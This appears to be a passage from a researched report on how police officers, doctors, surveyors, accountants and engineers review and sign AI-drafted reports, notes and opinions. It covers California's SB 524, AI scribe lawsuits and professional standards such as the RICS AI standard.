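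Axon's study is weaker than the other in two more ways. Axon picked the narratives from customers who had agreed to share data, and officers had presumably chosen when to use the tool, so they may have used it on simpler incidents. The other study used reports from a randomised trial. Axon also did not ask its experts to rate accuracy, which matters more to a court than terminology. The two sets of results are mostly compatible, because a report can be better spelled and more orderly without being more accurate, but they conflict on readability. Axon suggests that Draft One's language is more accessible to ordinary readers, but Adams and the other researchers measured longer words and harder sentences in the AI-assisted reports, which jurors may struggle with.

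### Whether a draft changes what an officer remembers

Officers who use Draft One sign an acknowledgement that the report matches their recollection, but they sign it after reading the draft. The City of Boulder, Colorado, whose police use the tool, presents it as an advantage that a draft "can provide details they may have forgotten". If those details are on the recording, they may make the report more accurate, but the officer is then attesting to something she learned from the software and may come to believe she remembers.

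Officers may also remember less if they stop writing reports. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, argues on Just Science that making notes, writing a report and then reviewing it fixes an event in memory. He fears that an officer asked about her report at a murder trial a year later could reply that the AI wrote it and she signed it. Adams makes a similar point from experience, as he has forgotten incidents he attended but never wrote up. The argument is reasonable, though the Manchester trial did not test officers' memories.

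Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, study the more serious possibility that errors in an AI-generated report alter what people remember. They had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and began the next stage 24 hours later. They examined how an AI-generated report affected memory and perceptions of the incident, and whether safeguards reduced the effect. The delay is realistic, as officers often finish reports after a shift. The main limit is that participants only read about the incident. An officer can compare a wrong sentence with what she saw and heard, and often with video, but she may also have attended several other calls that day.

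Whether an AI draft contaminates an officer's memory depends much on the order of work, so the ACLU's view that the problem can't be solved even in theory seems too strong. Adams suggests that officers start with an outline, handwritten notes or a spoken account, let the AI put it into good English, and then edit every sentence. An officer who records her own account first at least has her memory on record before a draft can change it.

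An officer using Draft One can dictate or type notes before generating a narrative, and can do so even without a recording. But Axon does not store the notes, and the audit trail shows only that she supplied some, so nobody can later compare what she remembered unaided with what the software wrote. A department could solve this by having officers save a short account in its own records system before they open the drafting tool. That would use up some of the time the tool is meant to save, and might be worth doing only for serious incidents.

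### What SB 524 gives a defence lawyer

Suppose police stop a man at night in California, and an officer shouts to her partner, "Watch his hands, he's going for his waist." The AI draft of her report changes this to "The suspect reached into his waistband", and she signs it unchanged. The video is too dark to show his hands, and the prosecution relies on that sentence to justify a search.

The notice gives the man's lawyer a reason to investigate. She could not have recognized the AI draft from its prose, because supervisors with two decades of experience could not, and detectors do worst on edited AI drafts. The notice requirement is also easier to enforce than a journal's disclosure rule, because the department's logs show who used the software. The audit trail identifies the recording the software worked from, and when the lawyer listens to it, she finds that nobody said "into".

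The first draft helps the lawyer most. If it contains the phrase word for word, the lawyer can ask whether the officer saw the hand go inside his clothing or only accepted the software's wording. If the draft had "toward" and the officer changed it to "into", the lawyer learns that the officer chose the stronger word, which may be even more useful. Without the draft, the officer could sincerely say that the words were her own. The draft can also protect the officer, since it would show that an error like the one King County found came from the software.

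The officer's signature adds much less. Officers already vouched for their reports before AI, and a signed statement that they checked the facts does not show how carefully they did so. The signature does make it harder for them to blame the software in court.

The rule that a draft is not the officer's statement mostly helps the prosecution. It is fair in one sense, because the officer should not have to answer for a sentence she deleted. But the defence lawyer probably cannot present the draft as an earlier, inconsistent account by the officer, and a prosecutor might argue that the draft falls outside the witness statements the defence is entitled to see. SB 524 requires agencies to keep the draft but not to hand it over, so the defence lawyer will have to request it and may have to argue for it.

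Even a lawyer who gets the first draft may not be able to tell which words came from the officer and which from the model. The law requires agencies to keep only that draft, but Draft One lets an officer discard a draft, add details and generate another, or ask for a shorter version. A phrase in the final report that isn't in the first draft could have come from the officer or from a later draft that nobody kept. The officer's typed and dictated notes aren't kept either, so a detail in the first draft could have come from her or from the model. California could fix both problems by requiring agencies to keep every draft and the notes behind it. An earlier version of SB 524 would have required them to keep all the drafts.

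Omissions are harder to detect. If the man had stood still with his palms open and nobody mentioned it, the draft and the signed report would both leave it out, and comparing them would not reveal the omission. Only the video could show it, and in this case the video is dark. Even when the video is clear, the lawyer may not have time to watch it in a minor case heading for a quick plea.

The record is also of little use at a first hearing like the one in Phoenix. Under SB 524, Fenzel would have seen a notice that AI had written all or part of the report, which is no more informative than Truleo's notice. The first draft would have been in the agency's files. If police attached that draft to the report they submit to the court, the judge could at least see whether it mentioned the smell of alcohol or the trooper had added that detail.

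## Medical notes drafted by AI scribes

A doctor who signs a consultation note is partly a witness, like an officer who signs an incident report. She vouches for what the patient told her and what she found when she examined him. She also gives a professional opinion in the diagnosis and plan. Many doctors now use an AI scribe, software that listens to the consultation and writes the first draft of the note.

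Many people rely on these notes. The next clinician may use them to decide how to treat the patient, and an insurer may use them to decide what to pay. If the patient sues, a court may read them years later as the best evidence of what happened. Patients can often read their notes online.

### From the consultation to the signature

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes how AI scribes draft medical notes. A phone or other microphone records the conversation, and speech recognition produces a transcript. A language model then condenses the transcript into a note, often following a template. Some products also choose clinical codes, write letters or suggest a referral. The clinician reads the draft, edits it and approves it for the patient's record.

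MDA National (2026), an Australian doctors' insurer, reminds its members that an AI scribe produces a summary, not a transcript. Suppose a patient says, "I'm fine on the stairs, but I did get a tightness carrying the shopping on Sunday." A draft based only on the first half of his sentence could read "No chest pain on exertion." A doctor approving a dozen notes at the end of the morning may forget that he mentioned the tightness, and a cardiologist who later reads the note may give him a less urgent appointment.

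A scribe that works from sound also misses whatever happens in silence, such as a doctor listening to a patient's chest without stating the finding. Draft One's audio likewise cannot capture the smell of alcohol. The Medical Republic's *AI scribes require careful implementation and oversight* warns that scribes may invent examination findings and confuse positive and negative findings in a patient's history. An invented examination could mislead an insurer as well as a clinician. In Australia, notes drafted by a scribe must still satisfy the law on Medicare billing, according to Avant's *Artificial Intelligence for medical documentation*.

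### Checking the note, telling the patient, marking the record

US state medical boards, which license doctors and can discipline them, received a policy from their federation, the FSMB, in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, adopted its own policy in November 2024, published as *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*. English clinicians have NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (March 2026). *Ahpra introduces AI guidance for health practitioners*, by the law firm MinterEllison, summarises guidance from Ahpra, Australia's regulator of health practitioners.

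| Body | Must the clinician check the note? | Must she tell the patient? | Must she mark the note as AI-drafted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB | Yes | She should disclose AI use and get consent | No rule |
| AMA | Yes, AI may not create records without her consent and final review | Only if AI affects decisions about care, deals with the patient directly or writes text for the patient | AI use that affects the record should appear in it |
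| NHS England | Yes, every time | Yes, at the start of the session, but explicit consent is unnecessary | "Good practice" |
| Ahpra | Yes | She should tell the patient and must seek informed consent | Indirectly, if she records the consent in the note |

All four make the clinician responsible for the draft. A New South Wales regulator tells doctors in *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* (Health Professional Councils Authority) that there is "no safe point" at which they can stop reviewing. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2025) asks them to guard against automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine.

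The bodies agree much less on disclosure. Under AMA policy, a doctor who uses a scribe only to write notes seems to have no duty to tell the patient, but she should document the use. NHS England requires her to tell the patient and only encourages her to mark the note. Where the scribe does not connect to the record system, NHS England suggests a code labelled "Audio Dictation". A later reader would probably think the doctor had dictated the note herself, so the label could hide the use of AI.

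The FSMB's 2024 policy may change. In May 2026 the FSMB set up a workgroup to review it and look at consent, disclosure and documentation (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). At its 2026 annual meeting, the AMA added a recommendation that doctors train in the benefits and harms of AI before using it in medical records (Henry, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

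The two American bodies have also disagreed about who should be liable for errors. Law360 quotes Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, objecting that the FSMB's principles would make the doctor "solely liable" for harm from these tools. He thought liability should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. For a wrong sentence about a consultation, that is usually the doctor, because she was in the room. But she sees only her own patients, so she is much less able than the vendor, or a hospital that audits thousands of notes, to discover that a product drops negatives when patients have strong accents.

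England has recently come to depend more on the clinician's review. The second version of NHS England's guidance to managers treated a scribe that summarises with generative AI as probably a medical device, and so subject to device regulation. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, a letter from July 2026, reports new guidance from the medicines and devices regulator. Some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes "for review by a clinician" now fall outside device regulation. This is a reasonable way to avoid regulating clerical software too strictly, but part of the reason for the exemption disappears if clinicians approve drafts without reading them.

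### Why consent to recording is not disclosure in the record

Consent to recording protects the patient's privacy, so it has to come before recording starts. Disclosure in the record helps later readers judge how far to trust the note. A patient can agree to a recording while a cardiologist who later reads the note may still not know that software wrote the sentence about chest pain. A note can also be clearly labeled as AI-drafted even though nobody asked the patient for consent.

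Requirements for patient consent vary. NHS England lets clinicians rely on implied consent if they tell patients about the scribe and stop using it when a patient objects. It expects that clinicians may not have to mention the scribe every time once patients are used to the technology. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. MDA National tells Australian doctors that a waiting-room sign "will not protect you". It wants the record to show that the patient knew the scribe would listen and summarise, knew the doctor would check the summary, and knew what would happen to the transcript. Later readers of that record can then also see that AI was used.

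Consent may be patchier in practice than the guidance suggests. The campaign group Digital Rights Watch concludes in *Off the Record* that Australian clinics often use scribes without consent.

California police agencies must keep the first draft of an AI-drafted report as long as the report itself, but clinics treat recordings very differently. NHS England says the recording and transcript can be deleted once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless the organisation needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Its sample script for patients promises deletion. This makes sense for privacy, since few people want a permanent recording of themselves describing their symptoms. But if the patient with the tight chest later has a heart attack, the note will record that he had no pain on exertion, and nobody will be able to prove otherwise.

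Even when a recording is kept, the patient may have no right to it. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* covers one of the first US rulings on the question. A Washington judge treated the audio as an administrative aid, like handwritten notes, to which the patient had no right. In the UK, by contrast, a patient can ask for a copy of any recording that still exists, and the organisation must then pause its deletion.

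### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

In July 2025 Jose Saucedo had a routine physical at a clinic of Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group that had begun using the AI scribe Abridge that April. Saucedo says nobody told him about a recording or asked him to agree to one. He later read his notes in the patient portal and found a statement that he had been "advised" of the recording and had "consented", according to Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*.

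Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that Saucedo filed a proposed class action in San Diego Superior Court in late November. KPBS's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025) lists false documentation of consent among the claims. Saucedo says that when he contacted Sharp, it confirmed it had used the tool and apologised. Sharp has declined to comment on the litigation. These accounts rely largely on the complaint, which no court had tested when they were published.

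Saucedo's lawyers estimate that Sharp had recorded 100,000 patient visits, and ArcaMax notes that the suit cites a state law allowing damages of $5,000 per violation. If a court accepted the estimate and counted each visit as one violation, damages would total $500 million. The suit does not specify an amount, and some of those patients may well have agreed to be recorded.

According to Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent*, the AI itself appears to have added the consent statements. The wording might also have come from a template set up by someone at the clinic or the vendor. The difference matters for blame, because a person would have chosen the template's wording for every patient, whereas a model may have produced a sentence that such notes often contain. In either case, the software put an attestation into the note without evidence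 that it was true.

A clinician who asks for consent properly does so before she starts recording, so a scribe that works only from the audio cannot know whether the patient agreed unless she asks again once the recording is running. The draft could leave a bracketed gap for consent, as Draft One does for missing details, and the clinician would have to fill it in before signing. She might still fill it in by reflex, but she would at least have made the statement herself.

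If Saucedo is right, the case also casts doubt on review as a safeguard. Most errors in a draft are hard to catch because the clinician has to remember exactly what the patient said. To catch this one, she only had to know whether she had asked a question. She may have assumed that someone at reception had asked it, or she may have stopped reading a sentence that appeared in every note. The patient caught the error because he had been at the visit and read the note, an advantage that a journal's readers or a judge at a first hearing lack. That is a practical reason to show patients their notes and tell them when AI drafted the notes.

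Other patients have sued since. TechTarget reports a similar case against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, filed in a federal court in California in April 2026. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office* (O’Brien, 2026) covers one that relies on Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. A third accuses Dayton Children's Hospital of letting Abridge use recordings to improve its products (Van Alstin, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). These cases are mainly about who recorded and kept the conversation, so a clinic could lose one even if every note were accurate.

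### How often the notes are wrong

Many people have complained about errors in scribe notes, but complaints don't show how often errors occur. OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026) reports that in May 2026, clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, said Abridge often produced inaccurate notes that they had to correct. That entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is useful only as a lead to other sources. Unhappy staff are also more likely to describe a tool's failures than its ordinary successes.

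A published rate can mean very different things depending on the unit. Suppose that one sentence in 100 is invented and that a note has 40 sentences. If the errors are independent, the share of notes with at least one invention is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99% of its AI scribe's sentences are accurate even if a third of the notes contain something false. Many of those errors would be trivial, so a useful study also has to grade them by the harm they could do.

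Reviewers who read only the finished note can judge whether it is clear and well organised, but they need the recording to check whether it matches what the patient said. Police supervisors rating AI-assisted reports had the same difficulty, because they had not been at the scene. Even the recording does not capture an examination done in silence.

If clinicians make few edits before signing, the drafts may be good or the clinicians may not be reading them. Comparing the draft with the signed note shows what the clinician changed, but identifying what she should have changed requires the recording. A hospital that deletes drafts and recordings at sign-off cannot make either comparison afterwards.

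NHS England warns that scribes may do worse with some accents and regional dialects, speech impairments, and people who speak English as a second language. When the scribe has translated the consultation, NHS England suggests a further check by someone who understands the original language. The doctor's review is weakest in that case because she may not know what the patient said.

### How much time scribes save

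The evidence on clinicians' time is much better. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems between 2023 and 2025, 1,809 of whom received access to a scribe. They compared the change among adopters with the change among the other clinicians over the same period (a difference-in-differences method).

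Their unadjusted figures for writing notes show how it works. Per eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters went from 2.68 hours of documentation to 2.57, while the others went from 2.55 to 2.66. The difference between the two changes is

(2.57 − 2.68) − (2.66 − 2.55) = −0.22 hours

or about 13 minutes. Half of that is a rise among clinicians without a scribe. After adjusting for the individual clinician, the month and the number of visits, Rotenstein and colleagues put the saving at 16.0 minutes of documentation, about 10%, with a 95% range of 13.7 to 18.3. Total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes, or 3%. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Adopters saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

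Some groups saved more time than these averages. Primary care clinicians saved 25 minutes of total record time, whereas surgeons showed no clear saving. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half their visits saved 21 minutes. *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, the press release from Mass General Brigham, one of the hospitals, reports that only 32% of adopters used it that often. But that percentage counts as infrequent users 452 clinicians whose level of use is unknown. Without them, the share is 43%.

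At four of the five sites clinicians chose whether to adopt, so keener or more overloaded people may have signed up. Rotenstein and colleagues cite two randomised trials, which avoid this problem, though each took place at a single site. In one, a scribe cut documentation time by 9.5%, but a rival product did not cut it significantly. The other found a fall in total time spent in the record but, after excluding outliers, no significant change in work outside hours. Together these results support a modest time saving, and do so more firmly than the police trial in Manchester could.

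These findings do not show whether saving time is good for the notes. Documentation time includes checking, so a clinician who stops reading her drafts will look more efficient than one who corrects them. Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure errors or edits. They suggest that clinicians may spend some of the saved time on other record work, such as reviewing documentation for accuracy, but they did not track how clinicians used it.

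Their finding that revenue rose by $167 a month per adopter is similarly ambiguous. They suggest that the gain may come partly from better documentation, which lets clinicians bill more visits at the higher rates. The insurer owes that extra money if the scribe recorded work that the doctor did and would have forgotten to write down, but not if the doctor signed a note describing an examination that never took place.

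### Whether a checked AI note beats a rushed human one

It is fairer to compare AI drafts with the notes doctors wrote before AI scribes than with perfect notes. Doctors typed while the patient was talking or wrote from memory in the evening, and they left things out too. According to the FSMB, inadequate records were the basis of 6% of disciplinary actions by US medical boards from 2015 to 2019, before generative AI could have been the cause. A scribe can record a patient's passing remark about shopping even if the doctor is looking at her screen. NHS England expects scribes to produce fuller records and give clinicians more time with patients.

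Let d be the share of AI drafts with a serious error, c the share of those that the clinician corrects, and h the share of unaided notes with a serious error. Signing a checked draft is the safer practice if

d · (1 − c) < h

The review *For the Record* includes figures implying that human correction removed about 88% of clinically significant speech recognition errors, which gives a rough estimate of c for older software. But a misheard word often looks odd on the page, while a scribe's mistake tends to be a fluent and plausible sentence. Avant warns doctors against assuming that a note is accurate because it reads well. So c may be lower for scribes, and lowest for omissions.

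The value of h is just as important, and it cannot be measured from AI notes alone. A convincing trial would randomly assign consultations to an AI scribe or to the clinician's usual method and record all of them, with the patients' agreement. Independent clinicians who did not know how each note had been written would then compare the signed note with the recording, counting inventions, reversals and omissions separately. The researchers would keep the recordings and any AI drafts until this comparison was finished. An observer would have to log the physical examinations.

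The trial could also test whether the errors matter. One clinician would plan the patient's care from the note alone and another from the recording, and the researchers would count how often the plans differed. If AI notes led to fewer wrong plans than notes written by rushed clinicians, a few more small inaccuracies would be acceptable.

Such a trial should last longer than most pilots, because a doctor who checks every line of her first 50 drafts and finds nearly all of them correct may read the thousandth less carefully. Rotenstein and colleagues have solid estimates only for the first five months after adoption.

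## Signed opinions of surveyors, engineers and accountants

People pay surveyors, engineers and auditors mainly for their conclusions, whereas a doctor's note also records events. A surveyor estimates what a building is worth, an engineer seals a drawing to certify that she controlled the design, and an auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts contain serious misstatements. Banks, building inspectors and shareholders act on these opinions, often without the means to check them.

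AI can now draft plausible opinions for all three professions. In an article for the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, who work there, argue that such a draft is not advice, because the system accepts no responsibility for it. They think this is why clients pay for a named professional's opinion when they could run the model themselves. A professional body has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning doesn't depend on surveyors being more accurate than software. Unlike a bank that relied on a chatbot, a bank that lends too much on a surveyor's careless valuation can question her, complain to her professional body and sue her, and her insurer may pay.

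An opinion is also harder to check than a legal citation. Two competent valuers may give different figures for the same building without either being wrong. If a surveyor signs an AI's figure without forming her own view, the bank may never notice. RICS has tried to address this by requiring surveyors to show how they exercised their judgement.

### One lease under the RICS standard

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), the RICS standard on AI, became mandatory for RICS members and regulated firms worldwide on 9 March 2026. Pullinger and Rowlands wrote it with a working group of surveyors and outside experts. It applies only where AI has a "material impact" on a surveying service. According to RICS's FAQ on the standard, *Responsible use of AI*, using AI to book meeting rooms would not normally count, but using it to write emails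 to clients might.

Suppose a bank asks a firm to value an office building whose only tenant has ten years left on its lease. The firm's AI summary of the lease gives the correct rent and end date but omits a break clause that lets the tenant leave after three years. Sawhney and colleagues give an unusual break clause as an example of what an AI summary can mishandle.

The standard lists summaries that a surveyor relies on when writing a report among its examples of material impact, so it covers this one. The firm must record that it reached this conclusion, and why. It should have done most of the other work before the lease arrived:

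- It must have assessed in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for summarising leases, compared with, for instance, a trainee reading them.
- It must keep a register showing what the tool is for, when the firm first used it and when it will next review it.
- It must have a policy that sets out who is responsible for what, how people are to check the output and what training they get, at least once a year.
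- It must list the risks, including errors and bias, in a risk register and review them at least quarterly.
- It must have asked the supplier in writing about matters such as the training data and the supplier's liability, and recorded any missing answers as risks.

None of these steps deals with the particular lease, so a firm could do them all properly and still have a tool that misses break clauses, though a good risk register would warn surveyors to look for those clauses.

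Before using the tool, the firm must tell the bank in writing when and why it will use AI. The contract must explain how, "if at all", the bank can object, seek redress or opt out, and what insurance cover the firm has for AI, if that is available. Paul Beeston, a partner at the consultancy Rider Levett Bucknall, said at an event reported by RICS (2026) that some clients press for faster use of AI while others insist on keeping it off their projects.

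The firm may not upload private and confidential data without express written consent from "affected stakeholders". RICS's note for clients mentions only the client's consent. But a lease also contains the tenant's business terms, so a cautious firm might feel obliged to ask the tenant too.

The surveyor then has to judge whether she can reasonably use the summary and record her decision in writing. She must also state her assumptions, her main concerns about the summary's reliability and the reasons for them, whether anything could reduce those concerns, and how they affect the summary as a whole. An "appropriately qualified and named surveyor" must make or supervise this decision and accept responsibility for using the output. RICS wants the surveyor named so that someone can explain the decision and be held accountable for it.

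A careful surveyor might write that the tool handles rents and dates well but sometimes misses rights in the schedules at the back of the lease, and that reading the schedules would catch these. She would then read them and find the clause the summary missed. A hurried surveyor might write that the summary looks complete and matches the rent the tenant pays. She could fill in the same headings without reading the lease, because the standard does not expressly require her to read it. Like a doctor checking an AI scribe's note, she could easily miss an omission.

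The missing clause would matter a great deal to the bank. The present value of a yearly rent R over n years, at a discount rate r, is

V = R · [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] / r

At a discount rate of 8%, ten years of rent at £100,000 a year are worth about £671,000 today, and three years only about £258,000. The building's value would fall by less than the £413,000 difference, because the tenant may stay or the owner may find another. But the surveyor would have treated that sum as secure income when the tenant could leave after three years.

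If she decides she cannot use the summary, she must tell the bank in writing and give her reasons. If she accepts it, she has to show the bank her written decision only if the bank asks. A surveyor short of time therefore has a small incentive to accept it. The standard also doesn't require the valuation report to mention AI, so an investor who later buys the loan may not know that software read the lease.

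It also does not expressly require the firm to keep the summary. If the tenant leaves after three years and the bank sues, the firm will have the surveyor's opinion of the summary but perhaps not the summary itself. Without the summary, nobody can tell whether the tool missed the clause or the surveyor overlooked it.

The rules are looser for bulk work. If the bank wants the firm to value a portfolio of 500 leases, the firm generally doesn't need to scrutinise every summary under the standard. It must check random samples at regular intervals, though the standard sets no sample size, and it remains accountable for every summary, including those nobody read. If ten of the 500 summaries miss a break clause, a random sample of 25 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance.

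### Accountants and their existing duties

Accountancy bodies have mostly told members to apply their existing duties. The table compares four texts. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, published *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) published tax guidance, *application of PCRT to the ethical use of artificial intelligence tools* (2026). PCRT is a code of conduct for tax work that several professional bodies share. The CCAB, a joint committee of five British and Irish accountancy bodies, published a *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The fourth text is a paper by the technical staff of APESB, Australia's accounting ethics board.

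| Text | Work it covers | Status | What it expects of the accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRC, March 2026 | Audit | Issued as guidance | Judge how much testing and review each tool needs |
| ACCA, January 2026 | UK tax work | Issued as guidance | Review the output like a junior's work, consider telling the client, and consider keeping a record |
| CCAB, June 2026 | All accountancy | Draft for consultation | State AI use in the engagement letter and check every output |
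| APESB, August 2026 | Forensic accounting and valuation | Preliminary staff draft, not authoritative | Form her own opinion and tell the client about material AI use |

The FRC writes mainly for the teams that build and approve AI tools at audit firms. It separates the risk that a tool's output is faulty from the risk that an auditor misuses sound output. In one of its examples of misuse, an auditor has a tool find and summarise the leases in a set of contracts. The summary is accurate, but she mistakes it for a full summary of the contracts, so she doesn't look for other obligations that the company should have provided for in its accounts. A third risk is that the firm's audit method fails to meet auditing standards even when the tool works and people use it as intended.

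Two other examples show how much checking the FRC expects. In one, a tool summarises a company's board minutes, but the auditor must still read the minutes herself because the firm doubts that current models are consistent enough. In the other, a tool scores contracts for risk and picks the ones the auditor will test. Nobody reviews the individual scores. The firm relies on having tested the tool beforehand and on the auditor watching for signs that it is choosing badly.

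The FRC also accepts that a firm may tolerate more errors from a tool if the tool makes the whole audit less likely to miss a serious misstatement. That makes sense for auditors, who promise reasonable assurance and combine several procedures to get it. But the surveyor valuing the office building may have no other procedure that would reveal the break clause. The board minutes example is a better model for her, even though reading the lease uses up much of the time the tool saves.

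The tax guidance tells accountants to treat AI output as the work of a less experienced colleague and to be able to explain any conclusion to the client. It suggests keeping screenshots of prompts and copies of the web pages the answer drew on, mentioning AI in the engagement letter, and considering a second disclosure when delivering the work. The guidance leaves much of this to members' judgement, but anyone who breaches the underlying code faces the ordinary disciplinary process.

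The CCAB disclosed that it used AI to write its draft. Its ethics group gave several AI tools a template, an initial draft and links to existing guidance, then combined and edited the results. The group hoped this would get accountants talking about the subject. The disclosure lists the materials, the steps and the people who checked the text, which is more detail than most disclosures in journals and conference papers give. The CCAB also takes full responsibility for the content. The consultation was still open when two lawyers summarised the draft in ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* (2026), so the final version may differ.

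The Australian staff paper is the least official of the four but has the plainest rule about judgement. Accountants must form their own opinions and may not leave that to a colleague or to software. In one example, David is valuing a logistics business for a shareholder buy-out, and both sides have agreed to accept his figure. An AI model assumes that revenue will grow by 11% a year, based on an unusually good 18 months and the managers' optimism about a new contract, though the industry has historically grown by 4% to 5%. A much lower rate would cut the value by several million dollars, enough to change which shareholder benefits. David must support the 11% rate with his own evidence or replace it, and do the same for the discount rate and the long-term growth rate.

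A surveyor in David's position would be wrong to write only that the model's output looked reasonable. The model's explanation is fluent and contains no invented facts, so a rule against false statements would not exclude it. David has to ask whether he would have chosen 11% himself.

The APESB paper is less clear about lease summaries. It lists summarising documents among the uses that support an accountant's own work rather than contribute to the substance of her opinion. But it adds that the same tool may do either, and that she should ask whether it affects the opinion. In the lease example it would, because the surveyor's figure depends on how long the tenant has to pay. The paper also gives the example of a valuer who uses AI to summarise leases and other records and to draft parts of her report. It says she should describe the AI's help in the report, where readers other than the client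 can see it, whereas RICS only requires the firm to tell the client, before the work.

### What an engineer's seal promises

In the United States, an engineer may seal only work done under her "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers, a membership body, defines this as "being actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise and control the people who make them. Reviewing someone else's finished drawings is not enough if she had no part in developing the design.

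NSPE's ethics board applied this to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In the case, Engineer A is technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts has retired. Engineer A has AI draft a report on a groundwater contaminant, checks the facts against journal articles and searches online for copied phrases. Engineer A also uses an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to prepare plans for altering the groundwater system at the same site, gives them a cursory review and adjusts a few details. The client thinks the report reads as if two people had written it but finds it satisfactory. The plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local rules require.

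The board found Engineer A's use of AI for the report partly ethical. Engineer A had checked the text thoroughly, but had put the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission and had left out technical citations. For the plans, the board found it acceptable to use the tool but unethical for Engineer A to seal them without having been in responsible charge. The board compared good use of AI to directing an intern, where the engineer sets the constraints, challenges the recommendations and makes sure to understand the result.

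The opinion doesn't settle whether a thorough final check of the plans would have been enough. The board criticises Engineer A mostly for the cursory review, but under a literal reading of the definition it quotes, an engineer could not seal even a flawless AI design that she had checked line by line unless she had also taken part in developing it. She could meet the definition by setting the loads, materials and safety requirements in advance and making the main choices as the design takes shape. This is harder if an AI agent produces a complete set of plans in one go, and engineers will be tempted to treat a careful check as taking part in the design.

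The board seems inconsistent on disclosure. It argues that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant telling the client, under a rule on giving credit for others' work. But it concludes that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client unless the contract required it, and that engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

The state boards that license engineers enforce the rules on sealed work. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors issued guidelines in July 2025 that make licensees fully responsible for their work, however much of it AI did. Licensees must keep detailed records, including calculations, drawings and data inputs and outputs, to show that they were in responsible charge. A similar rule would require the firm in the lease example to keep the AI's summary. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors calls AI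 software a tool and notes that its rules do not directly ban it.

In Britain, neither the Institution of Civil Engineers nor the Institution of Structural Engineers had an AI standard in late 2025, according to *AI Readiness Across the Professions and What it Means for Insurers* (McArdle and Benz, 2025).

### Whether detailed rules are worth the paperwork

Insurance lawyers McArdle and Benz place the professions on a spectrum, from RICS, which prescribes procedures, to bodies such as the solicitors' regulator, which hold people to a standard and leave the method to them. Detailed rules make it easier to tell whether someone met the standard, while looser duties allow more freedom but lead to more varied practice.

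Many surveyors had doubts about the detail. RICS's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) reports that 86% of the 71 respondents to a consultation found the requirements clear, but only 61% found them realistic. Some worried about the paperwork for small firms, and some worried that keeping records on low-risk tools would distract from high-risk ones. Others thought a disclaimer, or the sign-off already required for valuations, should be enough.

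The working group called disclaimers "wholly inappropriate", because every client should get human judgement. This is a good answer, since a client who accepts the risk of AI errors gives up much of what she is paying for. The group also thought that adjusting the duties to each tool's risk would be too subjective to enforce. But it limited the record of material impact to uses that have one. That spares firms some paperwork, but a firm that wrongly decides a use is immaterial leaves no record of its reasoning, and RICS's disciplinary tribunal has the final say on which uses are material.

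The best argument for detailed rules is that a bad opinion can go unnoticed for years. A judge may discover an invented case within weeks, but the bank will learn of the break clause only when the tenant uses it or someone rereads the lease. By then the surveyor may not remember how she checked the summary. A record made at the time would show whether she thought about it.

A compulsory record can also become a formality, like the identical AI statement in 95 conference papers. CMS expects the standard to supply benchmarks for negligence claims (*RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors*, 2026). A surveyor who writes that the tool sometimes misses break clauses, and then misses one, would give the bank's lawyers useful evidence, so she may prefer to write something vague.

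The parts of the standard that concern a particular opinion seem more useful than those that concern the firm's use of AI in general. The named surveyor and her written reasons bear more directly on what the client is buying than the duty to ask suppliers about environmental impact, which RICS admits they may be unable to answer. A short rule that a qualified person must read every clause affecting the value, and keep the AI's output, would probably protect the bank in the lease example better than the registers do. Registers make more sense for a firm that processes thousands of leases, because nobody will read them all and a fault in the tool could affect every valuation.

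### Little evidence so far

RICS has published no results on compliance with its AI standard. Clarke (2026), who chairs its standards and regulation board, says that staff are using review visits to look at how firms apply the standard, and that RICS intends to publish the findings in early 2027. No disciplinary case under the standard appears to have been published either.

Stockdale, Miah and McCaffrey (2026), who are in charge of promoting AI at the construction consultancy McBains, write that firms have no formal way to confirm that they comply. McBains added AI risks to its existing risk register, reviews them quarterly and sorts tools into those it permits, restricts or monitors. The three describe this as an extension of what most firms already do. A surveyor working alone might find it harder, because McBains has a head of digital and data.

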